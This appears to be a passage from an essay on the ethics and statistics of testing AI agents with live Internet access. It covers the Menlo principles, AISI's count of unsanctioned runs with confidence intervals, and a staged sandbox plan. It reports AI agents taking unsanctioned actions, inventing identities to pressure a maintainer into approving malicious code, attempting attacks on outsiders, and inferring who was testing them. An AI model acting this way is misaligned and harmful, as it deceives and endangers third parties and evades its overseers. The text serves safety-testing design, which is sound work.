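*The Menlo Report* (Dittrich and Kenneally, 2012), published by the US Department of Homeland Security, sets out four ethical principles for research on computers and networks. It takes three from the Belmont Report of 1979, a foundation of American rules on medical and behavioural research, and adds a fourth on law and the public interest.

- Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves, normally by asking for their consent, and protecting those who are less able to decide. Researchers should also consider people whom they affect only indirectly, through computers or data.
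- Beneficence means assessing the likely harms and benefits systematically, then minimising the harms and maximising the benefits.
- Justice means sharing the burdens and benefits of research fairly.
- Respect for law and public interest means checking that the research is legal, being open about methods and results, and accepting responsibility for what happens.

None of the three studies had consent from the people it affected. American rules allow researchers to proceed without consent in some cases, for instance if the risk is minimal and they couldn't practicably do the research otherwise. The Storm study comes close to meeting that test, because nobody could have identified the recipients beforehand. Nobody could have identified Torpig's victims beforehand either, but the risk to them was more than minimal because someone could have stolen their data from the researchers, so it was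 essential to tell them afterwards. The Linux study is the hardest to justify without consent, since the maintainers' leaders were easy to find.

To assess beneficence, the Storm researchers compared what happened to recipients with what would have happened without the study. The comparison also favours the Torpig takeover, because during those ten days the stolen data went to people who wanted to warn the victims. It counts against the Linux study, because the maintainers would not have received those patches otherwise.

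Criminals were already running the Storm and Torpig botnets when researchers studied them. But if an AI agent attacks a stranger during a test, the attack happens only because testers started the agent. Testers who want to use a live network therefore can't rely on the Storm researchers' best argument, which depends on the harm already being under way.

The Linux study raises a problem of justice because a small group of maintainers did the work, while everyone who uses Linux would have shared any benefit. Something similar happened in AISI's July tests, where an agent invented several identities to press an open-source maintainer to approve malicious code. Both experiments depended on a reviewer's vigilance without the reviewer's agreement.

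Under the fourth principle, an ethics board can help only if researchers consult it in time and it asks the right question. The Minnesota board asked whether the study was research on human beings, when it would have been more useful to ask whether the study could harm people.

### Ten bad runs in 122

Deciding whether to allow live access also requires estimating how often things go wrong. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 runs, or 8.2%. If the runs were independent, the 95% Wilson confidence interval would be 4.5% to 14.4%.

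AISI gives the number of runs for two of the seven models. It says that GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from a single run, which leaves nine bad runs for Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Bad runs | Rate | 95% interval if runs are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4% to 35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |
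| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |

The runs were not fully independent, because some agents reused what an earlier agent had left on GitHub. AISI also says that the actions came mainly from one agent's sustained activity. For both reasons, the true intervals are probably wider. If the dependence halved the information in the data, the 122 runs would be equivalent to 61 independent runs, and the interval for all seven models would widen to between 3.6% and 17.8%. The published totals don't include enough detail to calculate the correct adjustment.

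AISI found no real-world harm from any of the ten bad runs, but ten runs are too few to rule out a high rate of serious harm. If a quarter of such runs caused serious harm, ten runs would still have about a 6% chance of causing none. AISI also says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people's vigilance.

### What 300 clean runs can show

Testers may see no failures at all. If an agent misbehaves in a share p of runs, the chance that n independent runs are all clean is

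(1 − p)^n.

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or approximately 3/n.

The approximation works for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. With 300 clean runs, the upper bound is about 1%. To lower it to 0.01%, testers would need about 30,000 clean runs.

A model can easily pass such a test and still be dangerous. If it misbehaves once in 1,000 runs on average, it has a 74% chance of completing 300 runs without an incident. A developer who then runs it 10,000 times should expect about ten incidents.

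The bound also holds only if testers notice every failure. If their review catches only 80% of bad runs, 300 apparently clean runs exclude rates above 1.25%, not 1%. Dependence between runs raises the bound more. In the earlier example of ten-run groups with a correlation of 0.3, 300 runs are equivalent to about 81 independent ones, so the bound rises to 3.7%.

### Why the figures don't carry over to a stronger model

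Confidence intervals and upper bounds apply only to further runs of the same model under the same conditions. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues similarly that statistical predictions apply to tasks from the same set, and that it is unclear how far they transfer to other contexts. A new model is a bigger change than a new task. *Declare and Justify* (2024) notes that testers can interact with an existing model but can only infer what a future one will be able to do.

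A clean record may also reflect an agent's lack of skill. Suppose an agent tries to attack outsiders in 8% of runs but succeeds in only 1% of those attempts. It would cause harm in 0.08% of runs and have a 79% chance of completing 300 runs without causing any. If a stronger model tried just as often and succeeded half the time, it would cause harm in 4% of runs, or about 12 times in 300. Counting attempts in the first 300 runs would have revealed this risk even if none caused harm.

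The rate of attempts can also rise or fall from one model to the next. GPT-6 Astra made attempts more often than GPT-5.6 Sol in AISI's supply-chain simulation, while two newer Anthropic models took severely harmful actions less often than Mythos 5. Testers therefore have to repeat the measurement for each model and reconsider its Internet access, which AISI was slow to do.

OpenAI warns in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

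### A staged plan for the AI agent

For the agent that has to break into a cyber range, testers could start with a fully closed environment and open it in stages. Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site, outlines a similar progression from simulated networks to monitored environments with authorised destinations, and then to live access in exceptional cases. Each stage below is justified only if testers have a question they can't answer at the previous one.

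| Stage | What the agent can reach | Question that justifies the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | A closed network with simulated services | Can the agent break in when everything it needs is inside? |
| Instrumented range | A closed, more realistic network with defenders, decoys and detailed monitoring | Can it still succeed when somebody may notice and stop it? |
| Approved destinations | The range and a short list of outside services | Is it failing for lack of a resource that testers can't copy into the range? |
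| Live access | Real systems whose owners have agreed to the test | Does the answer depend on real systems or people that no range can represent? |

In the simulation, testers should also count how often the agent tries to leave the permitted network, since an attempt there harms nobody. A closed sandbox can still reveal more to the agent than its operators expect. When AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in one, the agent identified the institute by name and reconstructed part of its research timeline. Testers should look for such leaks before they move on from the simulation, because an agent that knows who is testing it may behave differently.

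Testers use the instrumented range to find out whether a successful attack works only when nobody is watching. Ghanem describes how AISI builds defensive tools into its ranges. An instrumented range costs more than the simulation but adds little danger to outsiders, so the main reason to skip it is that the simulation has already settled the question.

Suppose the agent succeeds in 30 of 100 runs in the instrumented range, and in seven of the failures it got stuck looking for a manual that wasn't there. If the manual had turned all seven into successes, the rate would have been 37%. A company that had decided to restrict the model at 25% would do so either way, so it doesn't need to allow any outside connections. If its threshold is 35%, the manual could change the decision, but the testers should first add a saved copy to the range and repeat all 100 runs. They need to allow a connection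 to an approved destination only if a copy won't work, for example because the agent needs a live service that gives a different reply to each request.

The network has to enforce the list of allowed destinations, and testers should treat every service on the list as a possible way out. *Securing AI testing environments*, guidance from Australia's signals intelligence agency (ASD), warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It also recommends credentials that expire quickly and emergency shutdown procedures that staff have tested.

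Live access needs the consent of whoever owns the target. For example, a company might want to know whether the agent could get through its real defences, just as companies already hire people to attack their networks. The company's consent wouldn't cover its suppliers, its customers or the websites its employees use, so the testers would have to block the agent's access to them. If the test could affect employees, the company should decide beforehand how to protect them and when to tell them.

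People also have to supervise the test as it runs. Diario TI recommends human approval for any action that changes an outside system, and monitoring that can block an action before it has consequences. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warning that detection after an incident "will not be enough". Waiting for approval will slow the agent down and may lower its score. Testers can reduce these effects by pausing the test's timer while they decide.

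Someone other than a test's designer should have the power to stop the test. Diario TI argues that a team trying to measure a model's maximum ability shouldn't be the only one deciding whether a connection is still acceptable.

ASD (2026) advises giving agents in everyday use more autonomy only as confidence and safeguards mature. A test should follow the same order, and a new model should start again in the simulation even if its predecessor reached the last stage without an incident. Many tests, such as AISI's supply-chain simulation, never need to leave the closed stages.
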